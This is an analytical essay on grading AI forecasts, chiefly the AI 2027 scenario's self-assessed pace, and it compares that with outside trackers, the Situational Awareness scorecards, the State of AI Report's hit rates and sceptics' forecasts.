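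The second decision concerned an error in a published graph of METR's time horizon. The 80 percent time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that readers saw in April 2025, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the group's model that matched the scenario. The group reported both figures. The 1.04 figure is better for judging the model, but the 0.66 figure is better for judging the published forecast because readers had no other curve to rely on. If forecasters could be graded on corrected curves instead of published ones, they could look for errors only in the predictions that failed.

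The AI Futures Project concluded that its prediction about AI's effect on research speed had started too high, after METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. The trial came out after the scenario did. The group still graded the prediction from the old starting point and got a pace of only 17 percent. To see the effect of this, suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had research going 1.3 times as fast with AI as without it at the start of a year and 1.5 times as fast at the end, and that later evidence suggested the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The increase would be as large as predicted, but measured from the old starting point there would be no progress at all. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that its grade was "arguably" too harsh. The pace is a poor summary of this prediction,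 but the scenario still got the level wrong.

In August the group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included one of its worst results (SWE-bench), and its late-2025 predictions about computing power, which included some of its best. It also didn't grade the Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. Removing old results makes sense for measuring how fast AI is progressing now, but a record of how well somebody forecasts should keep them. The rise from 65 to 75 percent is partly due to this change in the list, so it doesn't show by itself that progress had sped up.

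The group's biggest error was its prediction about public interest in AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, so the group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. A reader replied that the group mostly hears from people who are already interested in AI. One of the scenario's authors conceded that anyone with no other information should trust the survey over the group's impressions. He also mentioned an argument for leaving public interest out of the pace, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice it. That would be reasonable for the next grading, but the group was right to keep the measure in this one.

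Finally, the milestone changed. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, while the August calculation used an automated coder at the start of 2027. The group describes the superhuman coder as similar but somewhat stronger, so an earlier date for the automated coder is reasonable. At a pace of 75 percent, the original milestone would arrive in about October 2027 instead of July. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues also reported that he had cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Readers therefore need to know whether a forecast moved closer because AI improved faster or because the forecaster now expects the milestone to require less.

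### What outsiders found, and a reversal in November

Some outside graders were more generous than the forecasters themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that progress was "roughly one month behind" the scenario, and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. But the SWE-bench prediction had not come true even by the end of the year, when the best score was 80.9 percent, according to Epoch AI.

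An independent tracker, whose maintainer has no connection to the scenario's authors, divides it into 53 predictions. AI agents gather evidence each week, and the maintainer approves any change of status. The count in spring 2026 was:

| Status | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The maintainer adds up the first three rows and reports that 51 percent of the predictions are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine that nobody can test yet raises the share to 61 percent, and also excluding the 13 labeled "emerging" raises it to 87 percent. The maintainer also writes that most of the predictions about AI's abilities are running late, though only four of the 53 predictions are labeled "behind".

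None of the six labels means "wrong". A prediction that misses its deadline is labeled "behind" and can keep that label indefinitely. The tracker does state on each prediction's page what would change its status, which most graders don't do. Adding a "wrong" label, with a rule for when it applies to a late prediction, would fix most of the problem.

The tracker also shows that some dangers arrived early, which an average pace obscures. Claude Mythos was finding long-unnoticed security flaws by April 2026, but the scenario had placed such an ability in early 2027.

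On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on research speed was five months ahead of the scenario, which moved it from one of their slowest measures to one of their fastest. They based this on the 1.7-fold speed-up they had inferred from METR's report on Anthropic, using METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration.

Part of the reversal may come from the new source, since earlier estimates relied on staff surveys and the group's own judgement. The low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the historical rate, would also change the conclusion. If AI caused 80 percent of that smaller increase, it would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. The scenario had roughly that speed-up in early 2026, when its algorithms were improving 50 percent faster, which makes overall progress about 25 percent faster if algorithms account for half of it. So METR's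 range allows for the scenario being most of a year too fast as well as too slow.

The November update also reversed Lifland's grade of his own forecast. A grade given years before a forecast is due mostly reflects the grader's current opinion. When the scenario came out, his median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. In August he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. By November he and his colleagues expected a stronger milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, sometime in 2027.

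Other people also revised their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress, with "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". The forecast has a date, but the word "potential" means that it wouldn't be shown wrong if no takeover happened by then. People could score it if it included a probability of takeover by November 2027.

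### Whether being slow can refute a scenario

A pace multiplier can describe almost any outcome in which AI keeps improving. At a pace of 10 percent, the automated coder would arrive in late 2042, and someone could still say that AI 2027 was wrong only about the speed. The group's method does allow for failure, because the group estimates a pace only after checking that events are "roughly on track" rather than "veering off in a different direction entirely". But the group hasn't said what pace would be too slow, or how many predictions must fail before the direction counts as different.

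The date in the title can't settle whether the forecast was right either. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was the most likely single year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. If someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 43 percent later or never, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. The note came more than a year before 2027, and Lifland's original median supports it, so it isn't an excuse for a missed date. But if 2027 passes without AGI, Kokotajlo and colleagues will have lost some credibility without having been refuted.

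If the scenario were right about direction and wrong only about speed, most of its predictions should progress at about the same pace. In February, however, the pace was 17 percent for AI's effect on research, 44 percent for valuation and about 116 percent for revenue. Measurement problems explain some of that spread, but when paces differ by a factor of almost seven, the average is little help in predicting when any particular event will happen.

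A stronger test would concern the scenario's causal argument, which depends on faster coding leading to faster research. If AI took over nearly all the programming at leading companies and research was going no faster a year later, changing the dates wouldn't fix the scenario. The authors could also agree on limits now, such as counting a pace below 40 percent at the end of 2027 as a failure (the number is arbitrary).

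Events up to late 2026 are a weak test because people who expect no sudden acceleration predicted many of the same things. As one critic put it, AI 2027 predicts steady progress until early 2027, then an enormous leap. The accuracy of the first prediction doesn't establish the second. Lifland objects that evidence to distinguish the views should appear before the leap, and METR's report is the kind of evidence he means. In February, though, the group expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether the leap would begin in 2027.

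### Two earlier predictions of the path to AGI

Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors call it surprisingly successful, though wrong about many things. They say that, more than a year before ChatGPT, it anticipated models that reason step by step, more computing power being used to answer each question, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda proved less effective than he had feared.

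These predictions were impressive in 2021, when few people expected such developments. But grading the scenario would also require counting the predictions that failed, which a list of successes leaves out. The scenario also stopped before its hardest part, AGI and beyond. In a post introducing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says he had meant to continue that far "but chickened out".

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* went further. Two years after its publication, the public scorecard that says in advance what would change its verdicts graded eight of the essay's predictions:

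| Prediction | Verdict in June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of the prediction |
| Open-source models fade | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
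| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The second verdict relies on a 2025 audit that found the predicted growth "roughly supported". Individual models fell above or below the trend by up to a factor of about three. At tenfold growth a year, a factor of three is about six months of progress, so the data would also have fitted a noticeably slower trend.

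The grader judges each prediction by what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, "not the most defensible retreat available in hindsight", and on that basis marks the essay's prediction about open-source models "wrong". Read narrowly, the essay predicted only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which is true. The grader uses the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depended on rivals being unable to get comparable models. Some readers still thought "wrong" was too harsh, since investors are clearly betting that proprietary models will keep an advantage.

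A different outside evaluation, in March 2026, had rated another prediction as the essay's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the evaluation's best figure was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that the deadline was still months away. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. If the prediction was about the whole industry, it came true almost exactly on time. Evaluators who grade a prediction before its deadline should at least mark the verdict as provisional.

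The March evaluation had also included little about competition between the United States and China until readers complained that this was the essay's central argument. Choosing which claims to grade can affect the overall verdict as much as the grades do. Claude did most of the analysis for the March evaluation and much of the research for the June scorecard, and both graders disclosed this.

### Counting hits and misses

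The State of AI Report (2026), an annual report whose latest predictions include "AGI 2027", uses a simpler method. It has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, each due within about a year. By its own count, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. The report doesn't edit old predictions, and it gives a reason for every verdict.

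They grade late predictions differently from the AI Futures Project. In 2018 they predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It hadn't happened a year later, so they recorded a miss, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". By 2022, chips were at the centre of American export controls. Under a pace multiplier, the prediction would count as right but about four times too fast.

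Both methods are useful. Counting misses helps readers decide whether to trust a forecaster's dates. But readers deciding when to expect automated research need to know how fast events are moving, which a bare "miss" doesn't show. Under the stricter rule, AI 2027's predictions about SWE-bench, valuation and China are all misses, and its revenue prediction is a hit.

Giving half credit for partial hits can also hide a change in accuracy. Of the predictions made in 2024, five were hits, two were partial hits and three were misses. For 2025, there were two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate fell from 50 to 20 percent when only full hits counted, but only from 60 to 45 percent with half credit. The writers, who grade themselves, advise readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

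Because the predictions came without probabilities, nobody can tell whether 48 percent is a good score. It would be excellent if each event had a 20 percent chance of happening and poor if each had an 80 percent chance. The writers say most of the events they predicted were unlikely, but they didn't publish estimates of how unlikely.

Their predictions through 2024 scored 75 percent on what the industry would do and 38 percent each on investment and geopolitics, counting partial hits as half. The last two categories had only four predictions each, so the gap could easily be luck. But AI 2027's China section failed in a similar way, by specifying what a government would do and when.

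The 2025 AI Digest survey asked about some of the same benchmarks as AI 2027, so readers can compare the two directly.

| Benchmark | Survey median for the end of 2025 | AI 2027's prediction | Best score at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 80% in early 2026 | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 85% in early 2026 | 82% |
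| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 85% in mid-2025 | 80.9% |

AI 2027 did much better on hacking, and the survey did better on machine-learning research. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AI 2027 was written later and three of its predictions were for slightly later dates. According to Epoch AI, some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what AI could do.

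The survey's respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. AI 2027 made a similar mistake. People who follow AI closely probably overestimate how closely everyone else follows it.

Another outside record, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), looks much worse for optimists. By August it listed five well-known forecasts as settled and only one as correct, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code that year. But the ledger's forecasts are chosen for being the "loudest", and bold claims get more attention than careful ones, so one success in five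 is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

One of its misses was Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI 2027 had predicted that in 2025 AI would "function more like employees", and the AI Futures Project graded that passage "fairly accurate". The two graders were assessing the same products in the same year, and neither forecast defined how many agents, doing what share of whose work, would make it correct.

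### Sceptics on the same terms

Forecasters who expected slow progress have done poorly over the past two years, at least on technical questions. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

The pace multiplier for this forecast is about 17, since the researchers allowed more than 29 years for something that took 21 months. Nobody would defend the survey as right except for the speed. Optimists who use this excuse for predictions of progress that were too fast should also accept it for predictions that were too slow, or concede that a large enough error in speed is an error.

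Other cautious forecasters made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Participants underestimated language models' scores on several benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, and Todd calls it "woefully off".

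In July 2025, former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted this kind of mathematical progress. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", which was a miss by the standard applied to Musk and Altman. Marcus has also had a hit, by his own count, with his forecast for 2025 about the tasks in his bet with Brundage.

According to Todd, people who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now have also been right. But Todd and most other forecasters expected the same, so this success doesn't favour the sceptics. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative to their scenario. If a sceptic wrote one with dated predictions for revenue, research speed and benchmark scores, people could grade both scenarios against the same events.

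Someone who doubts a forecast can help make it testable. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this unlikely, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. The post tries to define the prediction precisely enough to prove it true or false, and describes what would have to happen before then for it to be on track. The writer also wishes Anthropic had published such intermediate predictions itself.
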